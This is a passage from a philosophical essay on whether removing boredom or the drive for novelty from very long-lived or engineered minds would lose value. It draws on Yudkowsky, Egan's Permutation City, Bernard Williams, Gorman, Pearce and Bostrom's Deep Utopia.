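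Someone might object that this is parochial, and that the aliens should be free to enjoy their own future in their own way. Yudkowsky replies that he would be delighted by a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand. But wanting the future to be strange and varied is also a human value, he says, and such a future will only come about if someone who has that value works for it. This is a fair reply to people who picture a wonderful alien civilisation when they say they don't mind what happens, but it won't persuade someone who pictures the endless loop and still doesn't mind.

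### Peer and the table legs

Yudkowsky had already attacked a fictional case of this kind in his December 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*. The case comes from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which people live on after death as software. One of them, Peer, has a program called an exoself that can adjust any part of his simulated brain. When we meet him in his workshop, he is making table legs on a lathe from sugar pine, his favourite timber. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

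Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He could imagine carving one table leg if there were something to learn from it, but Peer learns nothing from the 162,329th that he didn't learn from the others. Yudkowsky says that if Peer is willing to edit himself to love this, he might as well edit himself to love noughts and crosses, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms. He adds that a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

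He takes the passage to imply that Peer has run out of better things to do, having already written comic operas, contributed to group theory and spent 67 years studying the brain. One commenter had read the book differently, and the novel supports that reading. Peer still wants novelty over the centuries, but he relies on his exoself to provide it by giving him a new vocation at random every few decades. The table legs just happened to come after the mathematics. When his partner Kate tells him that his work would bore the stupidest factory robot, he answers that he isn't stuck on any one thing for ever, and that he would soon repeat himself if he limited the range of options. He also believes that immortality would be meaningless in a machine with a finite number of possible states.

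Kate asks Peer why he can't let himself get bored with things and then move on. He finds the idea quaint and points out that she is dissatisfied most of the time. His timer spares him that dissatisfaction, but it is a poor substitute for boredom in one respect, because it runs regardless of whether he has finished learning. It could pull him away from group theory just before he finds a proof, or leave him at the lathe for fifty years after he has mastered it.

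An earlier chapter contains a much better example for Yudkowsky. Peer, whom Egan calls a happy Sisyphus, is climbing down a skyscraper that has no bottom. He has edited out any desire for food, sleep, sex, company or even a change of scenery, and the descent is the purest joy he can imagine. False memories make him feel that he has been climbing for ever, but when Kate interrupts him he finds that he has been there for seven minutes. Nothing in him would have made him stop, which makes him very close to the mind that replays its best experience.

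Peer's way of getting variety also has a drawback that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. In *Attempting Immortality*, a study of the novel, Farnell (2000) describes how Peer comes to see himself as an endless series of people linked only by the faintest memory, and gives up the idea that one real person lasts through all the changes. If an exoself can replace everything a person cares about, there may be no one in particular who enjoys the novelty.

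Some readers saw nothing wrong with the table legs. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* knew a mathematics professor who had made many bows as a hobby and still enjoyed it. Another asked for respect for the sheer pleasure of doing things, without having to justify the educational value of every action. A third argued that if Peer has wired himself to get ultimate satisfaction from table legs, then he is getting it, and no alternative is more meaningful. The bow-maker is a weak counterexample, because wood varies and a craftsman can go on improving for decades. The third commenter rejects the idea that an activity can be unworthy of someone who loves it, an idea that Yudkowsky's essay appeals to but doesn't defend.

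### Would the novelty run out?

If new things worth learning ran out, a drive for novelty would become a torment, and removing it would seem merciful. Yudkowsky spends most of *Complex Novelty* on this problem. He grants that the more someone learns, the less there is left to learn. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time learns that some arrangements are impossible, and that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces while leaving the rest almost undisturbed. A second cube, even a larger one, is less exciting because the main lessons carry over. Cleverer people learn faster and so run out sooner, and he jokes that Peer should make himself so stupid that every table leg is a new challenge.

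But a chimpanzee can't learn any of this from a cube. As minds grow, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others go from impossible to very hard, and Yudkowsky thinks the second group grows much faster. He expects that people who kept getting smarter would have to leave each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny fraction of what it offered. Like the commenter on *Utopic Nightmares*, he cites the busy beaver numbers as a sign that deep insights may never run out, though he calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

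One commenter thought the supply might fail for a different reason. If people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, a discovery would be new only to the person who first made it. Everyone else could have it at once, so learning it slowly would be a kind of pretence. The commenter doubted that the universe held enough natural problems for everybody, and couldn't see why solving one more arbitrary mathematical problem was better than turning one more table leg. One answer is that, under Yudkowsky's definition, novelty depends only on whether the learner's own earlier insights cover the thing, so a child who works out a known proof for herself has learned something new.

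That answer causes a problem, though, because if novelty depends only on what a person already knows, deleting some memories would restore it. Another commenter, who wasn't worried about running out, proposed doing this to enjoy everything afresh. The cellist could learn the suite, forget it and learn it again for ever, with real insights every time. Anyone who thinks this is just a longer loop must want novelty over the whole of a life, whether or not the person can remember it.

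### Whose boredom is it?

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known objection in the first comment on *In Praise of Boredom*. He asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or only his own. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. When they want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

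Hanson argues that many people want less novelty than Yudkowsky supposes. His second point is more damaging to Yudkowsky's argument. If people want new things for status, then novelty is an instrumental value for them, and a mind that had all the status it wanted could do without it.

One commenter replied that Hanson was missing the detail in these people's lives, which do differ from year to year, and that they would find a world nearly as repetitive as a video game unbearable. Another asked him whether they ate the same food every day and saw the same film each time they went to the cinema. Another suggestion was that people value novelty when they think about life in the abstract, even if their daily behavior rarely shows it.

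The first reply seems right. Liking a routine is very different from being willing to relive the same day forever, and a man who drives to the same office for thirty years still has new conversations there. So Hanson's contented winners don't show that people could happily lose the drive altogether. But the replies barely address his second point. Varied meals show that people like variety, which habituation alone could explain, and someone who rotates through thirty dishes need not learn anything from them.

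Defenders of Yudkowsky sometimes answered this by arguing that even repetitive activities involve learning. One said that people who love playing *Mario Kart* or rewatching *King Kong* may notice small details that others miss. Someone else replied that if novelty includes watching the same film over and over, we need a different word. This objection is fair, because counting more activities as learning makes it easier to claim that everyone wants to learn but harder to explain what is wrong with making table legs.

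Other commenters thought the theory described only one temperament. A reader of *Complex Novelty* asked whether paradise for a professional golfer would mean hitting a ball into a small hole over astronomical distances. Another would rather become a blob of pure pleasure than spend eternity proving theorems that made life no easier. A game designer answered that people who hate mathematics still enjoy the moment when something suddenly makes sense, and that good games are built around it. The designer's point makes the theory less narrow than it looks, but some people sincerely say they would choose the blob. Yudkowsky can't tell them they have misunderstood their own values just because he doesn't share them.

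The disagreement matters for Yudkowsky's larger claim that a future not shaped by human values would be nearly worthless. A contributor to *What is human morals and metamorals?* observed that humans vary too, so even a future built on one person's values could horrify someone else. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, one designed by people who love Mario Kart might be ruined for people who need a new game every month. If such differences are tolerable, value can survive more variation than Yudkowsky suggests, and a much weaker drive for novelty might be tolerable as well.

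### How much would one missing value cost?

Yudkowsky asserts in *Value is Fragile* that most value would be lost, but he doesn't derive the claim there. He says the full defence relies on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson replied that he had read and considered all of the posts and still disagreed. Another critic said the claim wasn't properly defined, because Yudkowsky never specified the range of possible values that the dull futures were supposed to come from.

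Suppose the best experience is worth one unit the first time, and each repeat is worth a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. Even an endless series of repeats is then worth only 1/(1 − *r*) units in total, which is 10 if *r* is 0.9 and 1,000 if *r* is 0.999. The total value of new experiences has no such limit. If each is worth half a unit, just over 2,000 of them are worth more than endless repeats at 0.999. So if repetition steadily reduces value, even very slightly, and worthwhile new experiences don't run out, losing novelty would destroy nearly all the value of a long enough future.

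The result changes completely if the value of repeats stops falling at some point. Suppose the suite is worth ten units to the cellist at first and never less than five, and new pieces are worth six on average. Over a very long life, she gets about a sixth less value from playing only the suite than she could have had. For an ordinary hedonist, a repeat that feels just as good is worth just as much, so *r* is 1 and the cellist gains by never changing. Bramble, who thinks purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves, would set *r* at 0. Yudkowsky must set *r* somewhere below 1, but his reason is that the endless loop strikes him as worthless, and he offers no further argument to people who don't share that reaction.

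It also matters whether repetition is bad within a life or across the whole future. The mind Yudkowsky imagines fills everything it can reach with one experience. A trillion people without the drive might each settle on a different experience and repeat it forever. Their future could seem quite varied as a whole, although nobody in it would ever do anything new.

Recent work on the long-term future partly supports Yudkowsky, but not his most pessimistic conclusion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series led by the philosopher William MacAskill, starts from the view that, without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. That fits the idea that a pleasant-looking future could still miss most of that value. But it also cautions against inferring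 that very good futures are very unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

On this view, how much value is lost depends largely on whether anyone is still trying to do better. If only the cellist gives up the drive for novelty, other people can still write sonatas, notice what she is missing and perhaps offer to change her back. A contributor to *What is human morals and metamorals?* similarly argued that a powerful agent with a badly chosen goal would make the universe dull only if it gained a lasting and overwhelming advantage over all other agents. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against an edit that everyone receives and nobody wants to reverse than against one that a few people choose.

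## Boredom as a perception of one's situation

In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams raises an objection to removing boredom that applies even if only one person does it. The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, whose heroine, Elina Makropulos, is 342 years old because her father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. Everything has become joyless to her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

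Williams uses Elina's story to argue that it is good that people die, and most of his critics have responded to that argument. He also considers whether we could imagine an endless life without the boredom. He thinks we could if boredom were only an unpleasant effect of living too long. But he thinks it can also be a "reaction almost perceptual in character to the poverty of one's relation to the environment". If we removed only that reaction, Elina's circumstances would be no better, and she would be less aware of them.

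Williams grants that being bored can be a sign of not noticing or appreciating enough, but he says that not being bored can be too. He suggests that one could keep an immortal man content at every moment by removing whatever reminded him of other times, interests and possibilities. The cellist who turns her dial may be in this position, enjoying the hundred-thousandth performance only because she has stopped comparing it with anything else she might be doing.

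### What would make boredom unthinkable

Williams says that only something that makes boredom "unthinkable" will do for eternity. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, compares this with the way most people find murder unthinkable. They are physically capable of it and can imagine it, but it isn't a real option for them. Likewise, an immortal would have to be unable to take seriously the thought of becoming bored, while bearing in mind that she will keep her character, commitments and self-awareness forever.

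Williams doubts that any activity, even endless intellectual inquiry, could absorb a person at every moment if she keeps a definite character. If she did lose herself in it completely, it would no longer be clear that she was the one living this life, or that it offered any hope of satisfying her present desires.

Pearce predicts that people will one day be physically unable to feel bored. That wouldn't satisfy Williams, who asks for a life that gives no reason for boredom, because a life can still be dull even if the person living it can't feel bored.

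The philosopher John Martin Fischer objects that the demand is too strong, since people are often bored in ordinary lives and their lives are no worse for it. Beglin replies that the stakes are different for someone who gives up the ability to die, because if she becomes bored with everything, she can never escape. He thinks this would feel terrible and would also be a poor life in itself, because she could no longer relate meaningfully to the things around her.

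A dial would prevent only the terrible feeling, but that feeling is much of what makes the prospect frightening, so an immortal might want a dial in reserve. Beglin considers a similar way out, permanent unconsciousness, and answers that anyone who needs it has admitted the choice is risky. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to refuse such a safeguard.

### The argument in steps

Williams doesn't set out his argument in premises, but it needs something like these:

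1. Boredom like Elina's is a response to a real fact, namely that her relation to her surroundings has become poor.
2. Removing the response leaves that relation as poor as it was.
3. Without the response, she is less aware of her situation.
4. Being less aware of her situation is a loss to her, even if she feels better.
5. So removing her boredom costs her something and does nothing to improve her situation.

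Even if all this is true, removing boredom might be worth the loss of awareness. The conclusion doesn't establish how much that awareness matters, and Elina's misery is considerable.

Premise 1 needs the most work. A perception can be mistaken, so if boredom is like a perception, there must be something it gets right or wrong.

*Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* describes a dedicated mathematician who, after six or seven hours of work, suddenly can't care about the numbers on the page, although mathematics is as worthwhile as it was that morning. Gorman infers that boredom depends on a person's capacities for taking an interest as well as on the quality of the thing. These capacities include attending to something, remembering it, assessing it and deciding how to deal with it. Gorman calls the aspects of a thing that engage them its "care-qualities", and thinks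 people can use them up. Someone who has seen her favourite film hundreds of times can still think it a great film, but she has run out of ways to engage with it.

This also lets Gorman answer Timothy Chappell's puzzle about whether climbing the same mountain twice by the same route, but in different weather, is repetition. We could call it repetition if it justifies boredom, but then we need to know what justifies boredom. For Gorman, an activity is repetitive in the relevant sense when it offers a particular person only care-qualities that she has already used up, and boredom is accurate when nothing else is left for her.

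### How boredom can be wrong

By this standard, a lot of everyday boredom is mistaken. Someone who watches four episodes of a television series in a row may be sick of it by the end and enjoy it again a few days later. Gorman attributes this to a kind of tunnel vision, in which repeatedly engaging with something in the same way temporarily closes off other ways of engaging with it. If the dial removed only this sort of boredom, the cellist would lose a false impression. That impression might be useful, since it gets the mathematician to stop for lunch, but Williams's argument gives no reason to keep it.

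Gorman contrasts this with "insurmountable overall boredom", in which a person correctly feels that nothing worthwhile will ever hold her interest again. This boredom is accurate by definition, so the definition doesn't help Elina work out whether she has it. A very bad month might feel much the same. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, find it implausible that everyone would run out of projects after only about three hundred years. If Elina still had something to live for but couldn't see it, she died because of a misperception, and a dial might have saved her life.

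Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also separate two conditions that people call boredom. In "content-boredom", which is Elina's, a person no longer has any categorical desires. In "motivation-boredom", a person still has projects she cares about but can't find the energy to pursue them. Some philosophers fear that immortals would suffer from motivation-boredom because they could always put off their projects.

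The two authors reply that someone immune to ageing and disease could still die by driving off a cliff, and they cite an estimate that such people would live for 5,775 years on average. Even a person who couldn't die would have to visit the pyramids before they crumbled and be there when her child first walked, or miss them. So an immortal who feels listless because she thinks there will always be time is usually mistaken. Restoring her energy wouldn't make her any less aware of her situation, so Williams's view should give no reason to object to it.

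It is harder to say whether boredom with the suite would be accurate, because that depends on what the suite is good for. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and got all there is to get from them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this treats art as a source of information. They point out that it would be strange to say that someone who has had enough friends has nothing more to get from friendship. In their view, the experience itself may be valuable, and its value may be inexhaustible. If they are right, a cellist who is bored by the hundred-thousandth performance is overlooking something that is still good, and the dial would correct her mistake.

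Gorman doesn't think repeated pleasure could do this, because boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. But people don't drink water because it's interesting, whereas the cellist presumably took up Bach partly because it was. The example shows that a pleasure can last, but a cellist whose enjoyment never faded could still be bored, and that boredom could be accurate.

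### If people could have been otherwise

Several critics argue that Williams mistakes a fact about some people for a fact about everyone. Thompson (2018) argues that our disposition to boredom may be "radically contingent", meaning that we could have had a very different one. Connie Rosati, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, observes that some people find nearly everything interesting and others are content with very little.

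Thompson's point that boredom is contingent is a good reply to the claim that every endless life must become boring, but it gives less support to the idea that removing boredom would be harmless. Eyesight is contingent too, and a person who lost it would still lose her awareness of what was in front of her. Whether we should change people's susceptibility to boredom, as well as whether we can, depends on whether they would then be missing anything.

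Rosati's two kinds of people may differ in this way. The inquisitive person probably escapes boredom because she finds more in her surroundings, so her relation to them is richer. The easily contented person might have found something others overlook, or might not have noticed how little there is. If an engineer offered to give the cellist one of these temperaments, Williams would have no reason to object to the inquisitive one, but he would want to know more about the contented one.

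Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing habitual from situational boredom. Drawing partly on a psychologically realistic account of how boredom forms, they conclude that Williams has no persuasive argument that an immortal must be bored. Their distinction also matters for the perceptual account, because a person's boredom is evidence about meetings if she is bored only in dull ones, but it is very little evidence about any particular activity if she is bored at meetings, parties and concerts alike.

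Trudel and colleagues suggested that people who are bored most of the time may have a range of acceptable engagement that is too high or too narrow, and asked whether treatment could reset it. If so, treatment would make their boredom more accurate. But Elina is also bored by everything, and Williams thinks she is right to be. Constant boredom can come from a badly set range or from a life that has nothing engaging left in it, and anyone who wants to remove the boredom should find out which.

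### Edits that change the situation

Williams assumes in premise 2 that removing boredom changes nothing else. That is true if the dial removes only the reaction. But on his account the problem is Elina's relation to her surroundings, and an engineer could change that relation by changing her.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think Williams pictures a person's possible projects as a library with a finite number of books, all of which an immortal would eventually read. On Beglin's reading of Williams, the library may be inexhaustible, and Elina's problem is that she can no longer care about reading any of the books. A problem of that kind lies in the person, so changing the person might fix it.

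Suppose an engineer improves the cellist's hearing and memory until she finds patterns in the suite that no one has noticed before. She stops being bored because she has more to engage with, and Williams should have no objection. Now suppose the engineer only widens the range of engagement she finds acceptable. The thousandth performance then satisfies her, although she notices nothing new in it and is no more engaged with the suite than before.

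Gorman defines care-qualities by what a particular person, given her dispositions, can care about. An engineer might therefore dispose the cellist to care about the same aspects of the suite however often she has used them, so that she would never run out of care-qualities. By Gorman's standard, Peer at his lathe is not failing to perceive anything, because the 162,330th table leg still engages him. Anyone who thinks Peer is missing something needs a standard that doesn't depend on his dispositions, such as Bostrom's interestingness.

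Gorman could object that interests of this kind are alienating. Williams held that people have to deliberate from what they already are, and Gorman infers that a person can't survey her prospects from outside, decide what she ought to find interesting, and then live for it. An interest adopted only to ward off boredom is like a passenger's interest in finding her seat on a plane, which she has only because she wants to get to London.

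This is a good description of someone who takes up pottery because she has run out of everything else. It fits an edited person less well, since after the operation she would love pottery for its own sake. But she would lack a history that led her to it, unless the change came slowly enough for each step to make sense to her.

Engineers could also make the suite new again by deleting the cellist's memories of it. Gorman thinks people might return to old projects with fresh enthusiasm after forgetting them, and that a thousand years away from the piano could be enough. But an intelligent immortal would work out that she had probably done this before, and might find it futile to start again. Some people wouldn't mind, but for those who would, the engineers would also have to prevent the inference, which means removing still more of what the person understands about her life.

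Beglin gives another explanation of why remembering "other times, other interests, and other possibilities" might lead to boredom. In the film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with an operating system and is crushed to learn that she is in love with 641 others. Beglin suggests that their relationship now seems to occupy a much smaller place in her life than in his. Something similar might happen to a person who lived long enough to have 641 great loves in succession. Each new commitment would make the earlier ones less distinctive, until that person's life no longer stood for anything in particular.

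On this account, the cellist's boredom with her six-hundredth favourite composer would be an accurate perception of her life as a whole. Beglin doesn't claim that this would happen to everyone. A person could commit herself to something because it matters to her now, without expecting it to define her whole life, and the six-hundredth composer might then matter as much as the first. She could also devote herself for ever to something with no end point, such as promoting justice.

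Gorman similarly thinks a few projects might last indefinitely, including the wish to paint one's best painting yet, which can return each time it is satisfied. Gorman is more doubtful that an immortal could stay interested by mastering every instrument and inventing new ones, since a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would soon be no more interesting than the last. Someone with a project that lasts would have little need of the dial.

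### Losing what one values

Mitchell-Yellin (2021), in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, argues that the whole debate pays too much attention to desires. It makes little sense to go on wanting a watch that is already on one's wrist, but people who value a watch go on thinking it's good, feel bad when it gets scratched, and see reasons to look after it. These responses usually start once people have what they value.

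If the things that keep people going are values, the greater danger is that the world will lose what people value, because nobody can protect a thing that no longer exists. Mitchell-Yellin gives natural landmarks and time at the beach as examples. Having a value for a very long time is less of a danger. To illustrate this, he points to a woman who has been married since she was eighteen and, in her eighties, holds her dying husband's hand and worries about whether he is in pain.

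Boredom would then sometimes be accurate about the world. A person who feels there is nothing for her here may be right because what she cared about has gone, or is going. If she can still save some of it, she has a practical reason to want to know. But she would probably learn of the loss sooner from grief or alarm than from boredom, and an edit aimed at boredom would not affect those.

Mitchell-Yellin also shows that a person can be wrong about what she values. A father busy with his children doesn't care that his watch has another scratch, but he digs frantically through the recycling when he realises he may have thrown it out. He had valued the watch all along, but tiredness had kept him from showing it. The cellist might likewise be bored with the suite for a decade, then discover how much it means to her when someone threatens to burn the last copy of the score.

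One of his examples fits a stable optimum uncomfortably well. A trustworthy oracle tells a watch's owner that it will be safe for ever, so he no longer needs to look after it or check on it. At a stable optimum, everything the cellist values might be as secure as that watch. She would still think it good, but she would no longer need to look after it or check on it, which is a large part of valuing something. If she became bored, she might be responding to that security.

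### Knowing without minding

Premise 3, that losing the reaction makes a person less aware, is doubtful if the dial removes only the bad feeling, because the cellist may still notice that the suite has nothing new for her.

Williams could reply that this is a lesser kind of awareness, like that of someone who can report a friend's death but feels nothing. The comparison has some force, but a widow who stops grieving after several years hasn't forgotten that her husband is dead, so a feeling need not last as long as the fact it responds to. Williams's argument is strongest against edits that stop the cellist from noticing at all.

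A hedonist will reject premise 4 because she thinks awareness matters only for how it feels and what it leads to. Williams offers hedonists no separate argument. People who aren't hedonists may also hesitate to accept the premise when nothing can be done about the situation, since few would withhold morphine from a dying man on the ground that his pain accurately reflected his condition.

Elina, however, can stop taking the elixir, and her boredom is part of how she knows that she has no reason to go on. With the dial turned, she would be content but would still have no categorical desires. Gorman describes an Eternally Sleeping Beauty who has no memory of being awake, has never formed any such desires, and surely isn't bored. The edited Elina would be like her, except awake. She would have no complaint about her life and nothing she wanted to stay alive for, and she might not bother to take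 her next dose.

In a later chapter, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman argues that escaping this kind of boredom depends on traits that people probably can't assess in advance. The cellist can't tell at forty whether her love of music will last ten thousand years. If she first removes every sign that it is fading, she may never find out. That is a reason to keep some way of noticing, though it needn't be painful.

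## Keeping boredom's function without its misery

People who want to remove boredom mostly object to how it feels, while people who want to keep it mostly care about what it does. If engineers could separate the feeling from the function, a cellist might drop a suite once she had finished with it, without first spending a miserable afternoon on it.

Boredom can be compared to physical pain. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and they often have health problems because nothing warns them of damage. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes Nick Bostrom's proposed remedy, an invisibly thin "exoskin" of sensors. If its wearer put a hand on a hot plate, the exoskin would contract the muscles to pull the hand away without causing pain. A similar device for boredom could monitor the cellist's engagement and make her put down her bow after a dull hour. It would work like Peer's timer,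 but go off when she had finished with something rather than at random.

But pulling away is the only sensible response to touching a hot plate, whereas a bored musician has many options, including trying the suite again more slowly. She would probably want to choose for herself. The more promising proposals therefore leave her with a feeling to act on, and change either how it feels or what triggers it.

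### Less wonderful instead of bad

Pearce would change how boredom feels. With gradients of bliss, a dull activity would feel less wonderful than an interesting one but never bad. He expects such differences to motivate people as pain and discontent do now.

Suppose feelings are scored from −10 to +10. The cellist's range from −5 to +5, and engineers halve each score and add 6.5, so her new range is +4 to +9. The hundred-thousandth performance of the suite, which would have bored her at −3, now feels like +5. An unplayed sonata that would have pleased her at +3 now feels like +8, so she still prefers the sonata.

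She would also take the same risks. Suppose she doesn't know the sonata, and before the edit it was equally likely to feel like +3 or −5. The average is −1, which beats −3, so she would have tried it. After the edit, the two outcomes are +8 and +4, and their average of +6 beats +5. Halving every value and adding a constant never changes which option has the best average. So for a mind that simply picks the best average, a difference between two good feelings can do everything the bad feeling did.

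The edit can change her choices if the engineers leave something out of the conversion. Suppose the effort of finding the score subtracts 1.5 points. Before the edit, trying the sonata came to −2.5, which was still better than the suite's −3. Afterwards it comes to +4.5, which is worse than the suite's +5, so she stays with the suite. The engineers could fix this by also halving the points subtracted for effort. Or they could give her a range from 0 to +10, which restores the old differences without any bad feelings, although the middle of her range would then be 5 instead of 6.5.

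People may not choose by averages, though. A guest who would leave a terrible party at once may stay for hours at a fairly good one, even knowing there is a better one down the street. If Elpidorou is right that unpleasantness is what seizes attention, the edited cellist could likewise know the sonata was better and still not get round to it.

Pearce replies that feeling good can make people more active. He says that many dopamine-driven states of euphoria strengthen motivation and widen the range of things that seem worth doing, unlike the dull contentment of a heroin addict. People in manic states fit this description. They may hardly sleep, talk without stopping and spend far too much money, so they don't need misery to get them moving. But they also find it hard to believe that anything is wrong, because everything feels right. Mania is therefore evidence that a happy mind can have plenty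 of energy, but much weaker evidence that it will notice the difference between +5 and +8, as the cellist must.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Pearce's plan to disable the processes by which the brain builds up tolerance. If the cellist never tires of the suite, her enjoyment of it may never drop from +8 to +5, and she would have no gradient to follow. But if her overall mood adapts, after a century she might experience +4 as misery, and boredom would be back. The engineers would have to let her tire of particular things without letting her get used to being happy, which is more delicate than switching off tolerance altogether.

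A hedonist who wants the cellist to stay in her best state could object that the compromise gives up pleasure. If her feelings spread evenly over the new range, they average +6.5, but she could have +9 all the time. Pearce accepts that some people may choose undirected ecstasy and calls this a legitimate choice in utilitarian terms, but he doesn't want it to represent his whole project.

Yudkowsky's followers would ask what the gradient tracks, because if the suite stays at +9 however often she plays it, she will repeat it forever. Someone who agrees with Williams would object that a mind whose lowest feeling is +4 can still rank its options, but it can't tell from the ranking whether any of them is worth having. An Elina with gradients might feel fairly good whether she sang or sat in silence, and slightly better singing. She would have to work out by reflection alone that neither gave her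 a reason to go on.

### When nobody has to feel bored

That last complaint is close to the problem that interests Bostrom (2024). *Deep Utopia* describes a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose and people can reshape human nature as they like. Unwanted feelings are easy to remove at this stage, which Bostrom calls technological maturity. He says this about alienation in a line quoted on steve.blog, the site of the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, and he treats boredom the same way. But removing the feeling doesn't make a life more interesting. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten raises the worry that people might feel happy and full of meaning, and be wrong.

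*God mode is boring* illustrates the same distinction with a hundred thousand monks in the deepest state of meditative bliss. Their well-being is extremely high, but nothing happens to them and there is no story to tell about them. The post treats interestingness as separate from well-being. It argues that monotony, more than low well-being, repels people from the philosopher Derek Parfit's imagined world of vast numbers of mildly contented lives.

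But people who want a story to tell are usually looking at a life from outside. Bostrom points out that interesting times are often horrible to live through, and that an uneventful, orderly future could be a great place to live. The monks might have no reason to envy the characters in a good novel, even if their own lives would make a terrible one. Anyone who counts their uneventful lives as a loss to the monks, and not just to readers, has to think that an interesting life is good for the person living it.

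Bostrom's main explanation of why people think interestingness matters is that our ancestors had an instinct for learning and a bias towards exploring, which helped them survive. He compares values that have come to matter for their own sake to flywheels, which keep turning after the original push has stopped. Like Yudkowsky's account of how novelty became a terminal value, Bostrom's explanation leaves open whether we should keep caring about interestingness.

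If we do, Bostrom's forecast is discouraging. He thinks objective interestingness will probably peak around the development of machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and might stay extraordinarily high for a decade or so. Then it would gradually fall far below even relatively stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries might already have been made.

He expects something similar within a single life, with each year bringing less that is interesting once a person has had the big ideas. He jokes that his lectures will probably never be as interesting to his listeners as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. A baby with a xylophone learns faster than an adult, but about far simpler things. The baby is therefore enviable only to someone who cares about the pace of discovery rather than how much a person understands.

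### Kaleidoscopes and cups of tea

According to Astral Codex Ten, one of Bostrom's answers to the prospect of a long decline is that people who had exhausted the art they could appreciate might change their criteria slightly and start to notice finer distinctions. The cellist could become fascinated by tiny variations in bow pressure that nobody had cared about before. Connoisseurs already do something similar, and sometimes the distinctions they find are worth noticing. But if people may lower their standard for novelty whenever they run out of new things, they end up like Yudkowsky's aliens, who count a game as new if a pixel is a slightly different shade.

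He also suggests that a life with no room for further growth need not be monotonous. It could resemble a living kaleidoscope, with fixed rules at one level and endlessly new patterns at another. This sounds like Yudkowsky's mid-level novelty, but Yudkowsky requires something to learn. A person who understands how the kaleidoscope works may learn nothing from the next pattern, though she might still find it beautiful.

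A more modest answer is to rely on small pleasures that may not fade with repetition. Bostrom concedes that a few decades of study might permanently use up the interest a person can get from Shakespeare. A nice cup of tea gives a smaller pleasure, but "you can always put another kettle on", and the 162,330th cup, on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Bostrom presumably chose that number because it is one more than Peer's count of table legs.

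Most people who find Peer horrifying have no objection to drinking tea, perhaps because tea takes up a few minutes of a day that contains other things, while making table legs takes up Peer's whole life. Alexander imagines a stereotypical British aristocrat who also reads the paper, walks his dog and reads Jane Austen, and nobody thinks he has been cheated. But the comparison only helps while the rest of his day stays varied. If he stops enjoying literature, and then the newspaper, he will depend on tea for more and more of what makes his life good.

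Bostrom also says, in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), that very long-lived people might not want all their mysteries solved at once. Ignorance could become scarce, and people might save some for a special occasion, like a rare champagne. A thousand mysteries would last a century at ten a year, or ten thousand years at one a decade. Rationing doesn't add to the total, though, and at one a decade the cellist would still need something else to do between mysteries.

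He mostly offers other kinds of value for the time in between. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he starts with pleasure, which he thinks might be the most important, and adds the contemplation of beauty, truth and goodness. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball only with a club. Some purposes would come from other people. A friend may want the cellist herself to play at a wedding, and a machine that played better would not satisfy that wish. He also thinks there are "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, which we overlook now because urgent needs hide them, as the sun hides the stars.

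These are good reasons to think that life in a solved world could be worth living, but they don't show that it would be interesting. Bostrom acknowledges that such a life might require us to give up or rethink some of our values. Hammerton (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, a review of the book, raises a similar problem about meaning. Rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning, but Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another, so we can't tell whether the exchange is worth it. The same goes for interestingness. Someone will happily take the tea if they give interestingness little weight, but not if they think most of value depends on it. Some readers may not know which view they hold. After Bostrom's long discussion, Bayesian Investor was sure only of being confused about which kind of interestingness to value.

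### Two sceptical readers

Alexander doubts that Bostrom's substitutes would hold people's interest. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training plan exactly what she would lift in two years, the contest would only test who stuck to the plan, and a finalist could lose because she missed a session for her mother's funeral. Bostrom also relies on religious ritual as a source of purpose, but Alexander thinks going to church might feel like doing one's taxes if people discovered exactly which religion was true and what each act of worship achieved.

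He complains that the book contains several pieces of fiction but no story set in its utopia, and he isn't sure he could write one about lives that readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. Trying to write such a story is a useful test of whether we can picture these lives, but it may be too strict a test of whether they would be good, since stories usually need trouble. He most liked Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones without utopian technology, where a climber who fell into a crevasse could really die. He goes further and imagines people giving up their knowledge for a time, perhaps to live as Napoleon for a century. The cellist would then keep her capacity for boredom, but her new surroundings would give her less cause for it.

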